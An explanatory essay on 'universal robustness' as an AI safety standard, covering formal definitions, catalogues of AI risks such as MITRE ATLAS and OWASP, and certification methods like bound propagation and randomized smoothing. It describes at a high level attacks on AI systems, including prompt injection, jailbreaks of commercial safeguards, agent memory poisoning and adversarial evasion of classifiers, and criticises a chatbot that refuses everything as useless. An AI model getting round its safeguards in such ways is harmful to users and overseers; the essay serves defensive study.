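# Universal robustness for AI systems: what proof against all known risks would mean

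## What it means to say that an AI system is proven robust

Universal robustness is a proposed safety standard for AI systems. A system meets it if it stays useful and can be proven to keep to a stated behaviour under every attack and every kind of failure on a list of known risks. The standard is modelled on older fields of engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) compares the aim with industry standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and judges that present methods cannot give such strong assurance about the most capable AI systems.

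"Proven robust" can refer to many different claims about an AI system. Some are modest and can already be proven, while others are so broad that nobody can state them exactly. Distinguishing them requires a few terms and one formula.

### Terms

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and most models today learn to do this from data. An AI system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window, content filters, or a connection to a company's files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its glossary. It matters for any proof because a theorem about a model may not hold for the system around it.

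Robustness means keeping a stated behaviour when inputs, users, data or surroundings change, whether by accident or attack. Published definitions agree on this but differ on the range of circumstances it must cover, and most of the dispute over universal robustness is about that range. Bengio and colleagues refer to safe behaviour in "a wide range of circumstances". The glossary entry for *robustness* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also refers to a wide range, and adds that the system should fail gracefully outside it. A technical report on neural networks from the standards body ISO, which the EU has adopted, goes much further. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025).

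Robustness is distinct from accuracy, security and alignment. Accuracy is how often a system gets ordinary cases right, and testers use it as the baseline for measuring any loss under stress. Security, in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, is resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaked source code, so it includes a theft that leaves the system's behaviour unchanged but excludes a dirty camera lens. Alignment, in the working definition that Casper and colleagues give, means that an AI behaves as intended. An AI may do so in every situation its developers tried and then stop doing so in the next one.

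A specification is the exact statement of the behaviour a system must keep. Writing one requires deciding which errors to tolerate. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should hide some harmless films if that keeps harmful ones out, with a shoplifting detector, whose operator may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves. One way to meet a specification is to use a guardrail, which is a rule, filter or classifier that blocks requests or outputs that violate policy. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, places guardrails at every layer of a system, from cleaning training data to checking the model and its outputs to protecting the network.

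A threat model specifies what an attacker or the environment can do, such as how many words of a message an attacker can change. A threat class is a family of attacks or failures that share a mechanism, such as poisoned training data. A certificate is a proof or statistical bound showing that a property holds under a stated threat model.

Certificates exist for small systems. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, built a text classifier and tried it on, among other things, spam. For a message $x$ their method computes a number $r$, the certified radius, such that

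$$\forall \bar{x} \in B_r(x): \; f(\bar{x}) = f(x),$$

where $f$ is the filter and $B_r(x)$ is the set of all messages within $r$ edits of $x$. An edit deletes, inserts or replaces one word. On test emails averaging 228 words the median radius was six. The certified filter sorted 97.81% of unaltered emails correctly, against 98.02% for an ordinary filter. The certificate concerns stability alone: if the filter has wrongly passed a piece of spam, it can be certified to go on passing it.

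### The standard as one formula

Let $S$ be the system and $K$ the list of threat classes. For each class $k$ in the list, let $A_k$ be the set of attacks (or accidents) that belong to it, and $\varphi_k$ the specification the system has to keep against them. Let $E$ be the set of conditions in which the system will run. The standard then reads:

$$\forall k \in K \;\; \forall a \in A_k \;\; \forall e \in E : \quad S, (a, e) \models \varphi_k$$

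The system meets the specification for every threat class on the list, under every attack in that class and every condition in the stated environment. The sign $\models$ means "satisfies". Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, likewise writes $M, s \models \varphi$ when a model $M$ shows behaviour $\varphi$ on input $s$. The specification has the index $k$ because different threats endanger different things.

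Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, reach nearly the same structure from the philosophy of science. For them, robustness is always a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. It also needs a domain, which limits the changes, and a tolerance, which limits how much the target may move. In the formula above, $\varphi_k$ holds the target and the tolerance, the pair $(a, e)$ is the modifier, and $A_k$ and $E$ make up the domain. People have to choose all of these. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that even when testers generate disturbances at random, they draw them from a domain that humans defined. The claim "this system is robust" is neither true nor false until someone has specified $K$, $A_k$, $E$ and $\varphi_k$.

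A system can satisfy the formula without anyone knowing it. Calling the system "proven robust" means that somebody has also derived the formula and that a sound verifier, one that never declares a false claim proven, has accepted the derivation.

Most claims of robustness lack at least one of the three "everys". Without "every attack", the claim is only that the system withstood the attacks somebody tried. Failed attacks, however many, don't prove the formula, because one successful attack would refute it. Casper and colleagues note that red teams, the people whose job is to break a system before outsiders do, sometimes miss flaws, and they cite a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Random sampling supports a somewhat stronger claim. If 3,000 randomly drawn messages all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one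 in a thousand messages drawn the same way would fail. But that bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who searches for messages that fail instead of drawing them at random.

Testing every possible input isn't feasible either. Vassilev points out that a single prompt to a current language model can hold a library shelf's worth of text, and that the Earth lacks the resources to test all the possibilities. Even for spam, the median certificate of Huang and colleagues covers more than $10^{38}$ altered versions of one email. A proof covers all of them by reasoning about the set as a whole. Theirs carries a 5% chance of error because the method estimates some quantities by sampling, but this is the chance that the calculation is wrong, and an attacker can't increase it by choosing edits cleverly within the radius.

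Without "every class", the claim is only a proof against one kind of attack, which can be very narrow. Several earlier certificates for text covered only word replacement, and Huang and colleagues note that inserting a single word invalidates them. Widening a class can also reduce the share of inputs that can be certified. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) studied a program that sorts news items by topic and certified it against changes to single characters, that is, typing errors. They could show for 38.80% of the test items that the program got the topic right and that no one-character change would alter its answer. With two-character changes, the figure fell to 13.93%.

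The third "every" is easy to overlook because the environment often goes unmentioned. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists in development. In Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. A proof that covered only well-lit images would have remained valid but would not have prevented this failure, which involved no attack. OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* gives a fair outline of what $E$ should contain: normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, "or other adverse conditions". The last phrase is sensible in a statement of principle, but a proof can't use it because it doesn't specify which conditions count.

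With all three in place, the claim is that the system is proven robust against the listed classes. This is universal robustness in the sense of the standard, and it is much weaker than "robust to anything", which has no list. A threat that nobody has described has no set $A_k$ to reason about and no $\varphi_k$ to satisfy, so there is nothing to prove. Read literally, ISO's "any circumstances" means robust to anything. Freiesleben and Grote add that if a target stays the same under every possible change to a modifier, then the modifier has no causal influence on it and the robustness is trivial. A single listed class can also be broad enough to raise the same difficulty. One example is the class of all adversarial prompts. No finite set of guardrails is universally robust against that class, according to a NIST news release of June 2026 on a proof by Vassilev.

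### A system that refuses everything

Suppose that each $\varphi_k$ forbids some kind of harmful output. A chatbot that answers every request with the same polite refusal then satisfies the formula for any list $K$ of threats that come in through its prompts, even though it is useless as a chatbot. The proof takes one line, because the output is harmless and does not depend on the input.

Hornischer proves that trying to exclude such cases by requiring more robustness, say that small changes never flip any of the system's decisions, makes matters worse. A behaviour is globally robust if, whenever a model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on every input within some fixed distance. Suppose that any realistic input can be turned into any other in small steps, each of which produces a realistic input. Then a globally robust behaviour occurs on every realistic input or on none. For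 example, an email that a filter marks as spam can be changed one word at a time until it becomes a letter from an aunt. If no one-word change ever flips the label, the filter marks the aunt's letter as spam too.

Any filter that sorts messages has a boundary between its categories, and messages right beside that boundary cannot have a certificate. Hornischer considers loosening the requirement by letting the distance vary with the input or by using a probabilistic notion of robustness. The distance varies in the spam certificates, since each message gets its own radius, which may be zero.

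For the standard, the lesson is about what to write into $\varphi_k$. "Never produce working malware" is a constant behaviour, trivial in Hornischer's sense, and a perfectly good thing to want. A capable assistant could satisfy it and still vary its answers in every other respect. The formula simply cannot tell that assistant from the machine that refuses everything, so the standard needs a second condition:

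$$U_E(S) \geq u$$

Here $U_E(S)$ is the share of legitimate requests that the system handles properly across the environment $E$, and $u$ is a floor fixed in advance. Usefulness must be measured on the same system that was proven robust. Otherwise, a developer could certify an overcautious version and sell a less cautious one. How much usefulness certification sacrifices depends on the task. In Huang and colleagues' work, accuracy fell by about a fifth of a percentage point on spam but by more than five points on film reviews. They suggest the larger drop may be because a single "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

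The usefulness floor does not guarantee that a system stays useful under attack. If an attacker can provoke the system into refusing other people's requests, it may meet the floor in ordinary use but still fail its users during an attack. Anyone who wants to rule this out has to list it as a threat class with its own specification.

### A spam filter and a forged sender

Suppose a mail provider installs a certified spam filter and announces that it is proven robust against misspellings. For a message with a certified radius of six, the claim holds for up to six misspelt words. A spammer who misspells seven is still using misspellings in the everyday sense, but the proof does not cover this change because it falls outside $A_k$.

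If the provider's system also delivers mail from a user's contacts without filtering it, the spammer can forge a contact's address instead of changing the text. The spam arrives, but the certificate remains true because it covers only the model and its text input, and the system never passed the message to the model.

The provider can fix this by adding forged senders to $K$, with a specification such as "no message gets a contact's privileges unless the server has confirmed where it came from". Proving that depends mostly on how the server checks identities, and has little to do with machine learning. If a spammer then breaks into a contact's real account and writes from there, the user gets spam again even though both proofs still hold.

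Each failure came from something that was not on the list, and each repair made the list longer. The value of a proof against all known risks therefore depends on three questions. Which threats belong in $K$, and who decides when one has become known? For a threat in $K$, how much of $A_k$ and $E$ can a proof cover when the system is larger than a spam filter? And what can anyone say, with or without proof, about the threats outside $K$?

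## Which risks count as known

The number of known AI risks is ten, 23, about 101 or 1,725, depending on the list. The lists are all in current use, but their compilers had different purposes and counted different things. The set $K$ in the formula is therefore undefined until someone specifies a list $L$, a date $t$ and a level of detail $g$; written in full, it is $K(L, t, g)$. A developer who promises robustness to "all known risks" has specified none of the three.

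### What the main lists count

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2) is a taxonomy of attacks that gives people who write other standards and guides a common language. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Even here, the number of entries depends on how one counts. The index has 36 lines but only 23 identification numbers, because some attacks appear under several headings, and only 21 different names, because "model poisoning" has three numbers. The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as the diabetic eye model's inability to grade badly lit images. Vassilev and colleagues also state that they do not intend it to be exhaustive.

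MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of what attackers do to AI systems, to help defenders plan. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as access to a model, and a technique is a method of achieving it. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, gives figures for the May 2026 release, and MITRE ATLAS (2026) has since reached release 2026.07. MITRE also grades the evidence behind each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Anyone who takes $K$ from ATLAS has to decide whether to include techniques that have only worked in research.

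The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes top-ten lists of risks to help developers decide what to fix first. One list covers applications built on large language models, and another covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with some independence. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agent list, with named incidents for six of its ten entries. Neither list covers the whole field alone. The language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and a memory, as the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

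The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks and describe in *The AI risk repository* (2026). They wanted a shared reference because people who discuss AI risk define the same terms differently and have several names for the same problem. Each entry records a risk as one document describes it, so a risk that ten documents mention can take up ten entries.

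| List | Edition | What one entry is | Entries | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | A type of attack with its own number | 23 | Vassilev and colleagues |
| MITRE ATLAS | May 2026 | A technique | About 101 (about 170 with sub-techniques) | CyberDefenders |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | A ranked category of risk | 10 | Invicti |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | A category of risk | 10 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
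| MIT AI Risk Repository | March 2026 | A risk as one document describes it | 1,725 | Slattery and colleagues |

Prompt injection shows how much the level of detail matters. The term covers input that makes a language model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend, whether it comes from a user or from a document the model reads. OWASP gives it one entry. NIST numbers prompt injection and indirect prompt injection separately. MITRE lists it as a technique with sub-techniques, and the MIT repository places it in a much wider category, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

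Not everything on these lists could go into $K$, because each class in $K$ needs a specification $\varphi_k$ that a system can satisfy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists "governance failure" and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, which no property of a chatbot would rule out. It also lists "lack of capability or robustness", and including it in $K$ would make the standard circular. A developer could use the repository as a checklist of risks to consider, but would have to pick out the entries that describe a system's behaviour before trying to prove anything.

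### How fast the lists grow

In October 2021 ATLAS held 30 techniques and 15 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021). By September 2025 it held 66 techniques and 33 case studies. It reached 84 techniques in November 2025, according to the security vendor Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in May 2026. MITRE added about as many techniques in those last eight months as in the four years before. A proof that covered every technique in the catalogue in September 2025 would have covered at most about two thirds of those in it by May 2026.

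Some of this growth came from new kinds of target. Most of the fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE ATLAS added in September 2025 concern agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, or sending data out through its tools. In 2021 there were hardly any agent memories to attack, so nobody had overlooked attacks on them.

Some of the growth in MITRE ATLAS came from extra work on the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, that helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. The list may therefore be longer because there are more attacks or because more people are recording them, and the totals alone do not separate these causes.

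The MIT repository has grown partly by adding risks that were already public. It began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents and has more than doubled since. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a British government paper from 2023 among the nine documents added in December 2025, so the risks in that paper had been public for about two years before the repository included it.

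The repository's broad categories have hardly changed in the same period. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains at the end of that year, and there are now 24, with the new one covering risks that arise when several AI systems interact. So the set of known risks has grown very fast or very slowly, depending on $g$.

OWASP's top ten is fixed at ten entries, but each entry can widen. In the 2025 edition, one entry covered leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives its model. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition renames this entry "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything else in the model's input that the user cannot see, such as descriptions of its tools. The entry on prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. A proof that a chatbot never reveals its system prompt would have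 satisfied the 2025 entry on leaks but would not satisfy the 2026 version. Entries can also disappear. Model theft had its own entry in 2023, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes model cloning in the current edition as one consequence of letting people use a model without limits.

Vassilev noted in a presentation that the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy was the first with an index, so there is no earlier count to compare. That edition covered agent security in less than a page. The draft successor by Hamin (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, came out on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on agentic systems and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so for now a claim about "all risks in the NIST taxonomy" needs to name the edition, because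 anyone selling an agent would need very different proofs for each.

### Instances, techniques and classes

People also use "known attack" for things of very different size. An instance is one recorded attack, such as a particular message that got a particular chatbot to write malware. A technique is a method that can produce many such messages. A threat class is wider still and includes messages nobody has written yet. In the notation of the standard,

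$$a \in T \subseteq A_k,$$

where $a$ is the instance, $T$ the set of attacks that the technique can produce, and $A_k$ the class.

A guardrail that only rejects messages matching a stored list of recorded instances covers far less than $A_k$. Vassilev proves that no such list can be complete if prompts can be any length. Adding harmless text around a forbidden request makes a longer prompt that the policy must also forbid, and this can be repeated without end, so the set of forbidden prompts is infinite. Real systems limit input length, which makes the set finite but still far too large to write out.

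This argument rules out a complete list of strings but does not by itself rule out a complete rule, because a single rule can cover infinitely many messages. The rule against forged senders, for instance, applies to every message anyone could send. To cover a class, a developer needs a description of the whole set $A_k$ and an argument that works for all of it.

The certified spam filter of Huang and colleagues lies in between. Each certificate covers a vast number of instances, but not an email that makes the same offer in entirely different words. Malware detectors have a similar gap. CyberDefenders describes repeated demonstrations in which researchers altered a malicious program so that a machine-learning classifier labelled it harmless, although it still behaved harmfully. The altered program is a new instance of a technique that defenders had known about for years.

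Blocking instances is still worth doing. Vassilev recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and adding them to the rules, since a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. In the NIST news release, he says the aim is to make finding another exploit cost more than attackers can afford. A defender can make progress towards that aim without covering a whole class.

The choice of $g$ is therefore difficult for anyone who wants a proof. A broad class such as "all prompt injection" stays current for a long time because it already includes next year's variants, but it may be too varied to prove much about. Mathematicians can work with a narrow class, such as changes of up to six words, but a list of narrow classes goes out of date every few months. Someone selling a proven system will be tempted to define the classes narrowly and advertise them under the broad name.

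### Known to whom

In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The team knew a powerful method of attacking such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built theirs to resist it. The National Security Agency also knew the method, and IBM kept quiet at its request. Academic cryptographers published the method around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, disclosed in 1994 that the team had known about it. For about fifteen years the cipher had a defence against a class of attack that was on no public list. Designers elsewhere didn't know to guard against it, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, which appeared in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

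So a risk may be known to an agency but missing from the literature, or known only to an attacker. Security specialists call an attack a zero-day exploit when it uses a weakness the defender doesn't yet know about. Vassilev says in the NIST release that once a hacker has found such a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. Both companies may still be unaware of the risk when the second attack happens.

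Developers may also have private knowledge, such as a working attack that their own red team found and nobody has published. If "known" means "on a public list", a company can truthfully announce a proof against all known risks while holding a record of such an attack. One fix is to define $K$ as the public list plus everything in the developer's own files, and to let an auditor read the files, but this depends on the developer keeping them properly. A public, dated list is a better basis for a standard because any outsider can check it, even though it will always lag behind what some people know.

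Public records of incidents are also biased. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that these incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for the rest. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the threat. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, even though the recorded incidents put it near the top.

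### Known and reasonably foreseeable

We can check whether a risk is known, in the sense of being on a list, by looking at the record. Deciding whether it was reasonably foreseeable requires judging whether a competent person would have expected it after a reasonable amount of thought about the system. These two tests often give different results. For example, ATLAS had no entry for poisoning an agent's memory before September 2025, but anyone who knew that attackers poison training data, and that agents were starting to keep notes between sessions, could have foreseen the risk.

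Attacks on an agent's memory are now on the list, but they are not a foreseeable risk for a spam filter that keeps no memory. Including them in $K$ for that filter would be logically harmless, because the set of possible attacks is empty and the formula holds trivially, but it would make the list of proven protections look longer than it is.

Laws tend to cover both known and foreseeable risks, and the EU's AI Act mentions known and reasonably foreseeable risks together. A proof can cover only the known ones, because "everything foreseeable" doesn't define a specific set of attacks. Foreseeability still requires the people who draw up $K$ to think about what could go wrong with the particular system and to include those risks even if no public list has them yet. After an accident, courts and regulators will judge with hindsight and may decide that these people didn't think hard enough.

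### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers have had to deal with the same problem. Their standard for it, ISO 21448 (2022), *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality*, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still fail to see a lane marking. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to steer itself. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

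| Area | Scenario | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | A lorry has stopped ahead on a dry, straight road in daylight. Engineers have tested this many times, and the car brakes. |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Low sun blinds the camera and the car loses the lane. Engineers know this happens. |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | A kangaroo hops across the road in front of a car whose developers had only ever considered animals that walk. |
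| 4 | Unknown, safe | A trailer carries a fibreglass whale. Nobody thought of this, but the car treats it as a trailer and keeps its distance. |

The kangaroo example is a real case from Volvo, which developed its large-animal detection in Sweden with moose in mind. When its engineers took the system to Australia, they found that it misjudged the distance to kangaroos, because it used the ground as its reference point and an animal in mid-hop looked farther away than it was. Any example of area 3 has to come from the past, because a scenario belongs to area 2 once engineers have described it.

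Work under the standard tries to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a hazard in area 2, engineers can improve the function or restrict it, for instance by adding a second kind of sensor or by handing control back to the driver when the sun is low. They search for hazards in area 3 through long test drives and simulations of unusual combinations of conditions, and each discovery enlarges area 2 for a while. Such a discovery adds to the list of known problems without making the car more dangerous. The same holds for an AI system when MITRE adds an old but previously unlisted technique to ATLAS.

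A proof of universal robustness would move every scenario in $K$ from area 2 to area 1 and leave area 3 unchanged. This can be tolerable for cars, because a developer may be able to argue that the remaining unknown scenarios are rare. That argument fails for deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 leaves to other standards. An attacker who has found a weakness in area 3 knows about it even though the developer does not, and can trigger it every day, however rarely it would arise by chance.

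## How robustness to one threat class is proven

Proof methods for neural networks have advanced furthest on one narrow threat class, small changes to an image. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each number by at most $\varepsilon$ can turn the image $x$ into any member of the set

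$$A(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The specification is that the classifier gives every image in this set the same, correct label. Most image files store brightness in 256 steps, so researchers usually write $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of 255. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each number can go up or down by one step, which nobody would notice. Even so, a 32-by-32-pixel image contains 3,072 numbers, so the set can hold about $10^{1465}$ different images.

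A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, therefore has to show that the correct label has the highest score for every input in the set.

### Interval bound propagation

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the total through a function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation does the same calculation with ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with the range $[x_i - \varepsilon, x_i + \varepsilon]$ for each input $x_i$ and works out a range for every neuron, one layer at a time.

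Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, where $x_1$ lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.1, 0.3]$. The total is smallest when $x_1$ is at its minimum and $x_2$ at its maximum, which gives 0.9, and largest in the opposite case, which gives 1.9. ReLU leaves the range $[0.9, 1.9]$ unchanged because both ends are positive. In the last layer, the verifier computes a range for the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score. If every range lies above zero, the proof is complete.

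The ranges that interval bound propagation computes are often much wider than they need to be. Suppose two neurons are identical, $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$. Both have the range $[0.9, 1.1]$. If a neuron in the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, the result is always 0. Interval bound propagation instead gives $[-0.2, 0.2]$, because it subtracts the largest $h_2$ from the smallest $h_1$ for the lower bound, and the smallest $h_2$ from the largest $h_1$ for the upper bound. It tracks each neuron's range separately and doesn't record that the two values are always equal.

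This error never invalidates a proof, because the reported range still contains every value that can occur. A failed proof doesn't show that the network is vulnerable, since the ranges may just be too wide. The ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers have to change how they train a network to keep the ranges narrow, and that the time and memory needed grow with the size of the model.

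### Branch and bound

One improvement is to bound each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the example above, $x$ is always positive, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is just $x$, and the verifier can work out that $h_1 - h_2 = x - x = 0$. It is harder when a neuron's total $z$ may be negative or positive. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the graph of ReLU has a bend in it, and the verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines:

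$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The verifier can choose the slope $\alpha$ separately for each neuron to get the tightest result.

As an example, a tiny network might compute $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Its output is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, so it satisfies a specification that the output never exceeds 0.6. Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit of 1. Linear bounds with the best choice of slope give 0.75, which is closer but still too high to prove the specification.

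The verifier can now split the problem at the bend of the first neuron. If $x$ is negative, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If $x$ is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly $x$, and the linear bounds give an upper limit of 0.5. Both cases satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into two cases and tries again on each. It can also split the range of an input, which works well if there are only a few inputs. Once it has fixed every ReLU to one side of its bend, the network is linear on that piece, and the verifier can find the exact answer by linear programming. So, with enough time, branch and bound either proves the specification or finds a counterexample, meaning an input that violates it.

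Verification can take an enormous amount of time, because a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In practice the number is usually far smaller, because small changes to an image leave many neurons on the same side of their bend and the verifier drops a case as soon as its bounds are enough to settle it.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Probably no method can avoid this growth in every case, because deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, and that a fast way to decide whether one exists would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

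The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a neural network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems in which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester carries out such a translation with only one hidden layer of neurons.

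Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only if $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such neuron for each clause, let the network's first output be

$$y_1 = 1 - (\text{sum of the clause neurons}),$$

which reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which mean nothing in logic. To exclude them, add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each variable $x$. This expression is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so the sum $y_2$ of these terms is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. Now ask a verifier to prove that no input gives $y_1 \geq 1$ and $y_2 \leq 0$. A proof exists exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies the clauses. A verifier that answered all such questions quickly would therefore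 solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many cases are easier. Manino made 100 of these problems, with up to 100 variables each and answers he already knew, to test verifiers. Four verifiers solved all 100 in 2026.

### Randomized smoothing

Another way to certify a classifier is to add random noise to its input. The developer uses the original classifier $f$ to build a second one, called the smoothed classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs $f$ on all of them and picks the most common label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to $f$.

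Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so these probabilities cannot change much. For Gaussian noise, mathematicians can calculate the worst case. When the attacker moves the image by a distance $\delta$, the first probability falls at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \delta/\sigma)$ and the second rises at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \delta/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The label is safe until these two values meet, at the distance

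$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse values are about 2.326 and $-2.326$, so

$$r \approx 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16.$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the changes or spread them out. A radius of 1.16 covers taking one colour of one pixel from zero to full brightness. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, which contains 150,528 numbers, it also covers changing every number by about three quarters of a brightness step.

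More noise does not always give a larger radius. If $\sigma$ doubles to 1 but the classifier then recognises only 80% of the noisy copies and gives the other 20% the runner-up's label, the radius falls to about 0.84. The developer has to find a noise level at which $f$ still works well.

The guarantee would be certain if $p_A$ and $p_B$ were known exactly, but nobody can calculate them for a real network, because they are averages over infinitely many possible noisy copies. The developer instead estimates them from a sample and puts a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ and an upper one on $p_B$ into the formula. If $p_A$ were below 0.99, the chance that 688 noisy copies would all get the same label would be less than one in a thousand. When they do all get the same label, the radius of 1.16 therefore holds with 99.9% confidence. Getting the same label for 100,000 copies would raise the radius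 only to about 1.9 at the same confidence.

There is still a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the true radius is smaller. The same is true of Huang and colleagues' spam certificates, though their method deletes words at random instead of adding noise.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any kind of network because the developer only has to run $f$, not track ranges through its layers. Cullen and colleagues also describe an alternative that limits how sharply a network's output can respond to any change in its input. If a label's score exceeds every other label's by at least $m$, and none of these gaps can shrink by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of $m/L$. Such methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but they work with fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller distances.

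Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can greatly change many pixels, so it usually falls outside all these certificates and needs a separate one.

### Certificates for a whole population of images

The methods so far certify one image at a time. A buyer or regulator may instead want to know how often an attack would succeed across all the images a system is likely to receive. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a statistical certificate for that rate.

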